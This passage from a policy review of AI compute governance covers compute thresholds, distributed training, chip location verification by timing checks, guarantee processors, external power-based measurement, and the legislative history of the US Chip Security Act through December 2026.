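| 1,000 | 4.2 years | 1.1 years |
| 100 | 6.3 years | 1.7 years |
| 1 | 10.5 years | 2.8 years |

The last row is a rough guide, since one chip may not have enough memory for the model. Even so, at the slower rate, a control that took five years to spread would still cover the run, which would then need several hundred chips. At the faster rate, one chip would be enough for the run long before the control was common.

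Barnett does not explain why the estimates differ so much. They probably measure different things, since the highest comes from a 2025 article by Scher whose title refers to "catch-up" progress, or reproducing an ability that another developer has already reached. A developer that is catching up knows the goal is possible, and may be able to copy published methods or train on a stronger model's answers. An estimate of how much more efficient the leading developers' own methods become each year would leave out some of those advantages, so it should be lower.

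Catch-up progress is the more relevant measure for a control meant to keep an existing ability away from others, and it is the less encouraging one. But if controls prevented the leading training run, followers would have nothing to imitate quickly and cheaply, and the slower rate would be a better guide.

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) makes a similar argument about chip exports. The British think tank calls the idea that chips are a permanent chokepoint outdated, because smuggling is reportedly widespread, developers can improve models without more computing power, and countries increasingly compete over how widely they use AI, for which smaller models are often good enough. Its main example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, which produced a competitive model far more cheaply than its US rivals by managing memory better and using synthetic data.

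DeepSeek is weaker evidence against hardware controls than it first appears. Chatham House accepts that export controls limit Chinese companies' computing resources. A company that finds more efficient methods because it is short of chips could presumably do even more with those methods and more chips. Chatham House would keep hardware controls and add limits on training computation, restrictions on how people use models, and checks on who accesses powerful systems through the cloud.

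A fixed threshold can also become too low or too high. Transformer's opinion article *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defends a threshold that slowly rises, so that only a handful of the largest developers have to test their models for dangerous abilities. Barnett says the threshold must fall if developers learn to train dangerous models with less computation. A threshold has to rise to keep attention on the newest and most expensive models but fall to keep a particular ability out of reach, so no single number could do both for long.

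Hooker would replace fixed thresholds with one that adjusts each year to the models then being released, and would combine computation with other measures of risk. *Training Compute Thresholds (2024)* agrees that computation alone is not enough, but calls thresholds a key tool to use alongside tests of what models can do. Chip designers should therefore avoid fixing the threshold in the silicon, because a regulator can put a new limit in a licence but can't change a circuit in a chip already sold.

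### Training spread over distant sites

Chips that train a model together usually exchange corrections after every step. Low-communication methods reduce this traffic by having each site train its own copy of the model for many steps, then share only the accumulated change. The sites combine their changes and continue training from the result. The sites that trained INTELLECT-1 this way synchronised once every 38 minutes, according to Ansari.

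This schedule greatly weakens the proposed limit of 1 gigabyte per second on links between groups of chips. At that speed, sending updates for a 70-billion-parameter model would take 140 seconds. That would make training far too slow if it happened after every step, but once every 38 minutes it would take up only about 6% of the time.

In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) distinguish distributed training, in which a developer uses several clusters, from decentralised training, in which many members of a community contribute hardware. Policy discussions often confuse the two. Both make a large run harder to detect because no single site has to be very big. Decentralised training is also harder to stop because no single operator could switch it off.

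Models trained over the internet have quickly grown to at least seven times the size of the 10-billion-parameter models that start-ups had trained across continents. Barnett cites a 2026 paper by Lidin and colleagues on Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model that they pre-trained over the internet with "trustless peers", meaning participants who did not have to trust each other.

Size alone does not put such a run at the frontier. By the approximation above, a model with 72 billion parameters would cross the EU's threshold only if it read about

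$$\frac{10^{25}}{6 \times 72 \times 10^9} \approx 2.3 \times 10^{13}$$

tokens, or 23 trillion. In 2025 Kryś and colleagues thought it unclear how far low-communication methods could keep up with the frontier. Covenant-72B makes the sceptics' case more plausible without settling it, because the leading developers' clusters have also grown.

Regulators could respond by capping the total memory of any unmonitored cluster, as Barnett suggests. If each site must hold a whole copy of the model, this would limit the size of the model that small sites could train together. Regulators could also lower the cluster size at which monitoring begins, but they would then have to track many more owners and intrude on more ordinary work.

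Distributed training is a greater threat to rules about clusters than to controls on individual chips. A GPU that needs a licence to run still needs it when it sits alone in a small office. But chip controls are less effective when few of the participating chips have them, and distributed training makes it easier to use older or unusual chips that lack them, because it can combine hardware from many places.

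### Why frontier work still depends on large clusters

Supporters of hardware oversight reply that the newest models still need enormous concentrations of chips. Barnett finds that relatively few large data centres hold the vast majority of AI computing power. Efficiency gains have not led the leading developers to buy less hardware, and developers have apparently used those gains to build more capable models instead. Ansari reports that the computation used to train frontier systems has doubled about every six months.

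This is a good answer to the claim that hardware has already stopped mattering, and it limits what follows from Mueller's argument. A government does not need to control all distributed computing to find a data centre with 100,000 GPUs. But this answer applies only to oversight of the most advanced models. An ability that needs such a data centre this year will need a smaller one next year, even as the leading developers build larger ones. Hardware controls could therefore delay the spread of a dangerous ability without preventing it.

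How long the reply will hold is uncertain. If distributed training continues to scale, Ansari thinks governments could lose the ability to physically detect frontier training runs within a decade. Barnett sees the same trends as a reason to track chips and develop monitoring now. Sceptics and supporters can therefore accept much of the same evidence and still disagree about whether the controls are worth building.

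### Which controls are ready

A control that does not yet exist is more exposed to all these changes, because the market will keep changing while engineers develop it. Ansari rated 20 mechanisms by maturity. "Currently deployable" mechanisms have working systems, and "near-term" ones need engineering but no fundamental research. Those that "require R&D" are plausible but have no working prototype, and nobody has a clear way to build the "speculative" ones. Where Ansari rated two versions of a mechanism differently, the table below uses the more mature rating.

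| Rating | Number | Mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | 9 | Cloud billing records, recognising workloads, power monitoring, trade-data analysis, physical inspection, cloud access control, export controls, reporting of large training runs, controls on chipmaking equipment |
| Near-term | 4 | Customer identity checks, location checks by software, attestation based on commercial hardware, external limits on networks |
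| Requires R&D | 6 | On-chip metering, attestation of workloads, proof of training, guarantee processors, off-switches, remote disablement |
| Speculative | 1 | Requiring several parties to approve a training run cryptographically |

None of the nine deployable mechanisms needs a designer to add anything to a chip. Treaties would rely most on metering, proof of training and off-switches, all of which still need research. A domestic regulator can order a company to hand over its records and punish it for lying, but a country checking on a rival can't do either, so it needs evidence that the rival can't easily fake.

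Proof of training shows how demanding that is. The developer would regularly save a snapshot of the model and record which data it used next. An inspector could then repeat part of the training and check that it produced the next snapshot. Ansari reports that researchers have proposed such methods but have yet to make them both secure and efficient enough. The two countries would also need a computer they both trusted to run the check.

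The ratings are Ansari's own reading of published work, and where sources disagreed, Ansari chose the more cautious rating. At least one rating, for workload attestation, is probably too low now because it was based largely on the multi-GPU limit that Blackwell systems have removed.

Ansari expects the missing mechanisms to take years to develop and spread, so they would arrive in a market with different chips and perhaps different leading designers. Physical inspection is the main exception. It is available now and has the strongest precedent in existing arms-control agreements. It requires many trained people and doesn't provide continuous monitoring, but an inspector can count the chips in a data centre no matter who designed them.

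## The case for controls that do not depend on one chip design

Some researchers want more of AI oversight to work like physical inspection, which needs little or no help from the chip's designer. They accept that the market will keep changing, so they would put controls where a change of chip matters least: in servers that time a chip's replies, security circuits that several designers share, a separate processor beside the chip, or power meters and network monitors.

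All of these methods still depend on the chip to some extent. A server can't verify which chip sent the reply it is timing unless that chip has a secret key, and a power reading is of little use to someone who doesn't know how much work the chip does per watt. The less a method needs from the designer of a new chip, the better it will carry over to that chip.

### Timing a chip's reply

Ping-based location verification relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A trusted server sends the chip a new random number to sign, as in attestation, and times the reply. The signature shows which chip replied, and the delay limits how far away it could be. If the round trip takes time $t$ and signals travel at speed $v$, the greatest possible distance is

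$$d = \frac{vt}{2}.$$

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km per second, so a chip that completes a round trip with a server in 10 milliseconds must be within 1,000 km of it. Singapore is roughly 2,000 km from the island of Hainan in southern China, so a chip that answers a Singapore server that quickly can't be on Hainan or the Chinese mainland, though it could be in Malaysia or western Indonesia. Some links are faster than fibre, so a stricter calculation would use the speed of light in empty space, about 300,000 km per second. The limit would then be 1,500 km, which still rules out Hainan.

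A quick reply to the test rules out distant places, but a slow reply does not rule out nearby ones, because the network may have been busy or the cable may have taken a long route. Several servers in different cities can narrow down the area, since the chip must be within range of all of them. The best accuracy is about 20 miles, according to a figure from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) cited in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). A third of a millisecond of unexplained delay can cause an error of that size. The method could not reliably distinguish a data centre in Singapore from one just across the strait in Malaysia.

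Export enforcement may not need to know more than which country a chip is in. Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling* quotes Tim Fist, a co-author of the CNAS report on chip controls, who expects the method to give a country-level location. Fist says this would be far more than BIS has now, because the agency doesn't know which exported chips to investigate first.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, proposed using timing checks to verify the location of AI chips in 2024. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* argues that a timing check would be harder for an owner to fake than a GPS reading, although GPS is more precise. IAPS estimated that a software-only version would cost less than \$1 million to set up and run for several years.

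The chip designer has fairly little to do. It must give each chip a key, provide firmware that answers promptly, and tell the verifier which public keys belong to which chips. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains that today's chips already have the hardware to communicate with a server, so a firmware update would be enough.

The chip industry has disputed this. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements in the proposed Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and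 did not respond to MIT Technology Review's questions, so this is only Foster's account, though it fits with the location tool Nvidia has since built.

A location scheme should carry over well to a new designer's chip. The servers and the calculation would stay the same, and the designer would only have to supply the key and the firmware. If a chip had no key, an owner could put a small signing device in the same server. The reply would then show where the device was, and someone would still have to check that the chip was beside it.

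### What CSET found

In *Tracking AI Chips*, published in October 2026, Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of CSET compared ways of checking a chip's location. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) interviewed Feldgoise about the results. By one estimate, smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026. The true number is very uncertain because some smuggling goes undetected. Prosecutors and journalists have exposed just over ten schemes, which give only a minimum for the number of chips smuggled.

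The study covered five kinds of method: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory management tools, and geolocation. Geolocation includes GPS, timing checks, and estimates based on the networks a chip connects to. Feldgoise and colleagues judged whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure, and repeatable. Only physical inspections and timing checks met all four criteria. The rest were not secure enough, and some were also hard to verify or inaccurate.

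The team compared the two remaining methods by simulating what each would cost and how many diverted chips it would find in more than 10 million scenarios. Physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than the other method in any scenario. That is a strong result, but all the scenarios come from one model, so a mistaken assumption about how smugglers would react, for example, could affect all of them.

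The two methods also work well together, and CSET recommends combining a timing system with a small number of physical inspections. A failed timing check does not by itself prove that a chip was diverted, but it helps inspectors choose which chips to visit. Suppose smugglers have diverted 10,000 of a million exported chips. Inspectors who visited 1,000 chips at random would find about 10 of the diverted ones. If all 10,000 failed a timing check, along with 20,000 lawful chips on slow networks, inspectors who visited 1,000 of those 30,000 at random would find about 333.

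CSET's recommendation would also suit a changing market. Feldgoise and colleagues want BIS to let companies use any method that meets the four criteria, at least at first. A designer whose chips could not answer a timing check could then sell them abroad by arranging inspections, and would have a commercial reason to add the check later. Tavenner reports that the checks would also make smuggling more expensive, although Feldgoise thinks nobody can know how much of it they would deter.

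Nvidia's GPU monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, was optional when the company announced it in December 2025. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require the service for neoclouds (cloud firms that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that the service already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. One Nvidia partner with a business in Malaysia told Martin that it would gladly adopt the tool if this helped customers get approval for GPUs. But as Voltgrid News points out, Nvidia did not say when the requirement would start, which chips it would cover, or what would happen to a cloud firm that refused.

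Fleet Intelligence depends on Nvidia much more than timing checks have to. The software on the customer's server is open source, so anyone can see what it collects. But the identity checks, as Nvidia describes them, use the company's own keys, reference values and verification service, so they would not work on an AMD or Google chip. A regulator that wanted one system for every designer's chips would have to run its own servers and obtain keys from each designer.

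A chip's location is also weak evidence of who is using it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore that could be running cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* treats verifying a chip's location, its user and its use as three separate tasks. Timing checks verify only location, so they would detect GPUs smuggled to Shenzhen but not a customer in Shenzhen renting the same GPUs in Malaysia over the internet.

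### Security parts that designers share

If every designer has its own kind of key, certificate and signed report, a verifier needs new software and new agreements whenever a designer enters the market. Shared security parts would reduce this work. In 2022, AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia announced Caliptra, the open-source project that CNAS suggests building on. A company can build the Caliptra circuit into a larger chip as that chip's root of trust and use it for attestation. OpenTitan, a related project that Google and several partners started in 2019, began as an open-source design for a separate security chip.

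A start-up could use either design without inventing its own security circuit. A verifier could read reports from several companies' chips with mostly the same software, and a location check or an operating licence could use the same key.

However, companies that share a circuit would normally still use their own keys to sign firmware and certify chips, and publish their own reference values. A verifier would therefore need a list of trusted designers, much as a web browser has a list of organisations whose certificates it accepts. Adding a company to that list is easier than learning how a new chip works, but someone still has to decide whether to trust the company, which is harder when it owns the custom chips it designs.

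Designers who share a part also share its flaws. If researchers found a serious mistake in a circuit that four designers used, all four would have to fix it, and a mistake in the silicon might be impossible to fix in chips already sold. But many more people can examine an open design than a private one.

An open design also doesn't prove that a factory built the chip as published. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) list checking this as an unsolved problem. An inspector would need a way to scan a finished chip and compare its layout with the published design. They also say that thoroughly checked open-source security circuits for AI chips still need to be developed, and that the leading designers still need to adopt them.

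The main designers already have security features of their own, but these protect different things:

| Designer | Attestation or root of trust | Founding member of Caliptra? |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | H100, Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs can sign reports on themselves under Nvidia's own root | Yes |
| AMD | Server CPUs can attest to an isolated virtual machine, including one that controls an Nvidia GPU | Yes |
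| Google | Titan security chips check servers as they start up, and Google verifies its data-centre chips remotely | Yes |
| Amazon | The Nitro system isolates customers' virtual machines using separate hardware, including network cards | No |
| Microsoft | The Cerberus design provides a root of trust for server firmware | Yes |

The features in the AMD, Amazon and Microsoft rows protect the server or the virtual machine. A report about a server helps a regulator only if it gives reliable evidence of which AI chips are inside. Being a founding member of Caliptra also does not show that a company's AI chips contain Caliptra.

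Shared parts would make it easier to add a control to a new chip, but they are not controls themselves. A chip with Caliptra could prove what firmware it was running. Its designer would still decide whether that firmware contained a meter or a licence check, unless the law required one.

### A separate processor beside the chip

A guarantee processor, rather than the AI chip, would check that rules are followed. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe a system that combines this processor with a secure enclosure to protect the hardware from tampering.

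Under a rule that limited a training run to $10^{25}$ operations, the guarantee processors in a cluster would count operations together and sign a certificate if the total stayed below the limit. The developer could show this certificate to a regulator or another country without handing over its model, data or code. The parties could later agree on a new rule and send it to the processors as an update, which the processors would accept only if enough parties had signed it.

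A promise about future work is harder to guarantee than a claim about past work. The enclosure only has to show signs of tampering to support a claim about the past, so that an owner could not secretly interfere with many chips. For a promise about the future, the guarantee processor must be able to stop the AI chip, and the enclosure must permanently disable the chip if someone breaks in. Otherwise, an owner who no longer cared about being caught could remove the guarantee processor.

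Companies already sell enclosures of the stronger kind, but only for small security processors. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four devices, all from IBM or Private Machines, with the highest rating under the US government's FIPS 140 standard, which covers physical protection among other things. Engineers would have to adapt such an enclosure to fit an AI chip and remove far more heat.

The guarantee processor also has to get information from the AI chip, and this is where it depends on the chip's designer. Petrie and Aarne consider four versions:

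| Version | What changes | What it needs from the chip's designer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | The server's CPU keeps a signed record of the code and data used | Existing attestation features | The owner can still run other software without the checks |
| Firmware | Existing processors on or near the AI chip run new code | Usually a signed update and substantial help | Security is limited to what the hardware already has |
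| Retrofitted hardware | A new card is added to the server, or replaces an existing part | Possibly help with access to the chip's memory | The owner may find it easier to disconnect |
| New silicon | The guarantee processor is part of the AI chip or its circuit board | Years of work on each design | Chips already sold cannot have it |

The software version is the quickest to introduce. The companies Mithril Security and EQTY Lab were working on versions of it in 2025. Hardware keys in the CPU and GPU sign a record of each program and data set that a developer loads, and an auditor checks the record. Petrie and Aarne think this may be secure enough for domestic regulation, because a company would find it hard to hide a major effort to defeat the system. They do not think it would be secure enough against a country with unrestricted access to the machines.

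New silicon would be the most secure option but the slowest. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that designers would need one to four years to add a guarantee processor to all the leading chips. The new chips would then need another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace older ones from frontier work, making the total 3.7 to 7.9 years. Petrie and Aarne wanted their system to be ready for large-scale use by 2027. Even if designers had started when the report appeared in April 2025, they would not have finished this process until the end of 2028 on the shortest estimate. New silicon would also tie the guarantee processor to one chip design, which removes much of the reason for having a separate processor.

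The case for portable controls is therefore strongest for retrofitted hardware. The most promising place for it may be the network card, which connects a server to the rest of the cluster. Training across many servers has to send data through these cards, which can also read the AI chip's memory. Modern cards already contain programmable processors and encryption hardware, and can handle 100 gigabytes per second.

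Data centre owners can also replace network cards. Petrie and Aarne note that Amazon was putting its own into Nvidia's NVL72 systems, which contain 72 GPUs each. This is good evidence that a company other than the chip designer can supply the part. Amazon is a very large customer, though, and chose to make the change for its own reasons. A regulator's card would have to perform as well as the one it replaced, or customers would resist it.

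A network card would miss data that GPUs exchanged within a server or rack over faster private links, so it would have to read the GPUs' memory to monitor a small cluster. Nvidia's confidential mode, which protects customers' privacy, currently blocks other companies' devices from reading that memory directly. Nvidia would have to change the mode to give the guarantee processor access.

A guarantee processor could also go on the module that manages the server. Many servers use a standard design for this module, called DC-SCM, and owners can replace the module without changing the main circuit board. The module already has access to information such as power use, but the main flow of data doesn't pass through it, so its readings would be easier to falsify.

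A more ambitious option is to build oversight into memory. All the leading AI chips use high-bandwidth memory, and three companies make most of it. These memory chips now have little or no programmable computing ability, but Samsung and SK Hynix have been trying to add some to run AI more efficiently. If they succeed, a processor inside the memory could record a model's contents and recheck a sample of the calculations. The same memory might be used with an Nvidia GPU, a Google TPU and a start-up's chip. Oversight would then depend on the memory makers, whose number has changed less than that of chip designers.

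The code that checks a rule would need some adjustment for each new chip, whichever version engineers chose. Petrie and Aarne recommend using the kinds of data that differ least between chips. Network traffic and power use are available for every design. Performance counters and the instructions a chip receives are more closely tied to one company's hardware.

Rival countries would also have to trust the guarantee processor. It is simpler than an AI chip and contains fewer trade secrets, so its designer could publish the whole design. Petrie and Aarne also suggest installing three processors from different manufacturers. All three would run the same check, and the result would be whichever answer at least two of them gave. For example, the United States and China could each supply one processor, and a country they both trusted could supply the third. However, a single compromised processor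 might still interfere with the AI chip.

As a rough guess, Petrie and Aarne think AI developers would pay 1–2% more for a data centre with these protections in normal conditions, 5% more if regulation required them, and 20% more if there were high-level support. For a \$10 billion data centre, 1–2% is \$100 million to \$200 million. That could fund a lot of hardware, but someone has to develop it first, and a start-up with one new chip would not want to bear the development cost alone.

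### Measuring work from outside

An early prototype of the guarantee processor uses only power measurements, which can be taken without any support from the AI chip. Baker and colleagues examine how much a verifier could establish with external devices like this. They focus on rules for work that uses thousands of chips for several months, and on states that may try hard to conceal a violation.

Baker and colleagues divide the problem into declared and undeclared work. An inspector must confirm that a developer trained its declared models as it said, and that those models meet the rules. The inspector must also account for everything else that happens in known data centres, and make sure no large group of chips is hidden elsewhere. Baker and colleagues identify six largely separate ways to do this. One uses security features in the chips, two use external devices, and three rely on people.

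One of the external devices is a network tap, which copies the data that chips exchange so that a trusted computer can compare it with the declared work. Baker and colleagues include Petrie and Aarne's system in this category. Some taps could be added to existing clusters, but the strongest versions would need new hardware next to the chips. If the chips encrypt their links, as Blackwell systems can, a tap is less useful unless the owner gives the trusted computer the keys. Designers also use different links, so a tap for Nvidia's NVLink would not fit Google's TPUs.

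The alternative combines simple sensors with a form of proof of training, in which inspectors rerun randomly chosen parts of each declared job on a small cluster that both sides trust. To rerun 1% of a job that used 10,000 chips, they would need about 100 similar chips for the same length of time.

Repeating the declared jobs shows that they were genuine, but not that they were the only jobs. Inspectors would therefore use power meters and other sensors to estimate the data centre's total computation. Suppose the estimate was $10^{25}$ operations in a month, roughly what 10,000 H100s do at 40% of their maximum speed. If the declared jobs added up to only $7 \times 10^{24}$, the developer would have to explain the other 30%.

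This method can't detect hidden work that is smaller than its margin of error. If the estimate could be wrong by 10%, the developer could hide $10^{24}$ operations every month, and the hidden total would reach the EU's threshold of $10^{25}$ in ten months. Baker and colleagues therefore treat the relationship between a job, a cluster's speed and its power use as an open research problem.

A new chip would make that problem harder for a while. The same power meter would work on any chip, but inspectors would need to know how many operations the new chip did per unit of energy. If they used an old chip's figures for one that was twice as efficient, they would count only half of its operations. The chip's designer could provide the figures, or inspectors could buy a few chips and measure them. Inspectors might not be able to buy a custom chip, in which case its owner would have to lend them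 some.

Repeating the work has a similar difficulty. Computers round off numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different answer. A GPU and a TPU don't add numbers in the same order. An inspector who repeated a TPU job on GPUs would have to accept small differences, and a developer might be able to hide a real change among them. Including every important type of chip in the trusted cluster would be safer, but it becomes more expensive as the number of chip designers grows.

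External measurement still carries over to new chip designs better than a control inside the chip, because inspectors can prepare for a new design after it reaches the market, without persuading its designer to add anything years in advance. The method can also cover chips already in use. But it requires access to the data centre, which a foreign government or a private owner can refuse.

None of these devices can find a data centre that inspectors don't know about. To find one, Baker and colleagues would rely on whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence agencies, with satellite images as an extra source. Methods that rely on people are the closest to being ready and the least affected by chip design, since an engineer can report a secret training run on any hardware. Their reliability is hard to estimate because it depends on how many people know about a violation,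 how loyal they are and how well they lie. Baker and colleagues expect states could probably get round both the on-chip and off-chip methods until research makes substantial progress, so the first international agreement might have to depend heavily on people.

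## The case against requiring chip controls by law

Chip designers have little commercial reason to add controls their customers don't want, so supporters of chip controls often ask governments to require them. Opponents think a legal requirement could defeat its own purpose, because a government can regulate only some of the world's chip suppliers, and buyers could switch to the others if its rules made the regulated chips less attractive.

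The two sides have argued about this most directly over the US Chip Security Act, a bill to curb chip smuggling. In early December 2026 it was close to becoming law as part of the annual defence bill, but in a much weaker form than its sponsors first proposed.

### What the bill would require

Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the *Chip Security Act* in the U.S. House of Representatives in May 2025 with seven co-sponsors, four of them Democrats. The original text gave the Secretary of Commerce 180 days to require location verification on every covered chip before export. Licensed exporters would also have to report any credible sign that a chip was in the wrong place, had reached the wrong user or had been tampered with.

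The original bill could have led to much stronger controls later. It would have required the Secretary of Commerce to study ways of verifying what chips compute and ways to "modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips. If the Secretary found any further control appropriate, Commerce would have had to require it within two years of finishing the study.

Huizenga's supporters soon gave companies more choice. A July 2025 draft in the U.S. House of Representatives listed audits and company certifications as acceptable mechanisms. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version with a similar list in March 2026, and Huizenga filed another such version in June as an *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), meant for the House's defence bill. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) compares the first two versions, and the table adds the June text.

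| | May 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First controls due | 180 days after enactment | One year | One year |
| What they must check | Where the chip is | Whether someone has illegally diverted it | Whether someone has illegally diverted it |
| Acceptable methods | Location verification | About four, including audits and timing checks | Audits, attestations by trusted companies, timing checks, or anything else Commerce finds convincing |
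| Reports of diversion or tampering | Required | Required | Commerce may require them |
| Further controls | Commerce must require any it finds appropriate, within about three years | Commerce may require them, within about four years | Commerce may require them, within about four years |

The later versions of the law would not require changes to the chip. Commerce could accept a visit by an auditor who counted the chips, or a signed statement from an American cloud company that it still had all of them. Such a company attestation need not involve the cryptographic kind that a chip produces.

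Rehman, who disclaims legal expertise, thinks the bill has become too weak. The bill calls for "periodic" audits, which an owner could prepare for, but inspectors looking for hidden chips need to arrive at short notice. Rehman also objects to the deadlines. Four years is a long time in this market. Nvidia began selling the H100 in 2022 and had moved on two generations by 2026. But Commerce could act before the deadlines.

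The June amendment also includes wording meant to reassure the industry about off-switches. Nothing in it directs the Secretary to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing would stop a chip working outside a permitted area.) Nor does it direct the Secretary to mandate location checks that need physical changes to hardware. This wording is weaker than a ban, because it does not clearly forbid the Secretary from requiring a kill switch.

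### How it reached the defence bill

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act a week after prosecutors indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). Bloomberg Government describes a voice vote, while *Bipartisan Huizenga Legislation to Curb AI Chip Smuggling Passes Committee*, from the Office of Rep. Bill Huizenga, reports a 42–0 vote. Either way, the bill had little open opposition on the committee. Its chairman, Brian Mast, argued in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) that a country exporting advanced AI chips needs confidence that they won't reach the Chinese military.

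A bill with that much support can still wait years for its own vote, so its backers sought to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news story republished by the Office of Senator Jim Banks, reports that in July 2026 senior senators put the Chip Security Act into a package of changes to the Senate's NDAA, along with the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act. The AI Overwatch Act would stop sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months, and the MATCH Act would press US allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China.

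The House passed its defence bill on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, MeriTalk reports, while the Senate's was stalled. Negotiators then had to agree on a common text. In August three right-leaning groups, including Heritage Action, asked House leaders to make sure that the chip bills passed (Chalfant, 2026, *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs*). But Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, argued for leaving them out of the defence bill to avoid harming the AI chip industry.

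Supporters of the chip measures appear to have won. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the measures on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott's approval was the last one needed and that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include all three bills. As of 4 December, the leaders had not released the final text, so the deadlines and the menu of options could still change, and both chambers still had to vote.

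### Is tracking feasible?

The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) has opposed the bill since 2025. That July, it and TechNet, another industry group, wrote to the House Foreign Affairs Committee about the "burdensome" tracking requirements, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. They wanted a full review of technical feasibility and standards before Congress legislated. The SIA later went further, calling the requirements "untested, and potentially infeasible."

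Representative Bill Foster, however, says Nvidia told him privately that chip tracking is feasible. In the November 2026 interview with MIT Technology Review, which Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarises, Foster recalled Nvidia's representatives saying "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster has an interest in the bill's success, but less than three weeks after the interview Nvidia said it would make its own monitoring service compulsory for some foreign cloud firms.

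Foster and the SIA could both be right. Nvidia already has the keys and the verification service, but the SIA speaks for many companies, some of which may have neither. A requirement that is easy for Nvidia to meet could be hard for a start-up making its first chip.

Transformer reports a complaint that the original 180-day deadline was unrealistic because major changes to a chip's architecture take two to three years. Petrie replies that Nvidia's documents show the necessary key is already in its processors. IAPS estimated that a firmware-based system might take as little as six months, which would still have left no time for delays. The later deadline of one year leaves some room for them, and a designer that misses it could presumably use audits until its chips were ready.

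Timing checks would cost little compared with the chips. IAPS estimated that a worldwide system would need 100 to 500 new servers at about \$25,000 a year each, or \$2.5 million to \$12.5 million a year. Spread over a million exported chips, the higher figure is \$12.50 per chip a year. A demonstration on H100s used servers that Google already rents out, so the cost could be lower.

Critics could more fairly call chip controls untested than infeasible. A demonstration on a few cooperative machines can't show how many false alarms a worldwide system would raise. If 1% of a million lawful chips failed a check each month because of slow networks or faulty software, officials would have 10,000 cases a month to sort out. The June amendment partly allows for this. If Commerce required companies to report failed checks, it would have to give them reasonable time to repair the mechanism first.

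### Back doors and new weaknesses

Nvidia's public objection is about security more than cost. When Chinese authorities questioned in 2025 whether its processors were safe to use, Nvidia responded that its chips had no kill switches or back doors (hidden ways round a system's security) and argued that both were bad ideas. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, a Washington non-profit, has also warned that chip controls could introduce new vulnerabilities.

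If an off-switch lets a government stop a million chips with one signing key, anyone who steals the key can stop them too. Hospitals, banks and armies would all depend on that key staying secret. The Clipper chip is a well-known precedent. The US government promoted this encryption device in 1993, and it gave officials a way to decrypt phone calls. The cryptographer Matt Blaze found a serious flaw in the scheme a year later, and few companies adopted the chip.

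A timing check carries much less risk. The server only checks and times a signed reply, so it cannot change or stop anything. Transformer points out that neither this method nor the bill requires a kill switch or a back door. Audits add nothing to the chip, but a timing check needs extra software and a network connection, and some owners keep their most sensitive machines offline.

The bill's sponsors took the security objection seriously from the start. The May 2025 text required Commerce to study whether each further control would create new vulnerabilities, and the June text requires it to prioritize reducing confidentiality and cybersecurity risks. Both versions would also let the Secretary keep a record of the location and current user of every exported chip. Opponents have reason to worry about that record, which would be valuable to thieves and foreign intelligence agencies. Rehman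 thinks keeping it should be compulsory because it could later help verify a treaty.

A chip company may also fear the legislation that could follow this bill. Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU, and the licence would be checked before the chip could connect. This resembles the operating licences that Petrie and CNAS propose, and Nvidia's objection applies much more strongly to it.

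### Would buyers go elsewhere?

A foreign government choosing chips for a national data centre might not want hardware that reports to Washington. Transformer sets out the argument that a mandate could drive such buyers away from American technology and make Chinese suppliers such as Huawei more attractive. The US would then lose sales, and a larger share of the world's AI chips would be outside any American control.

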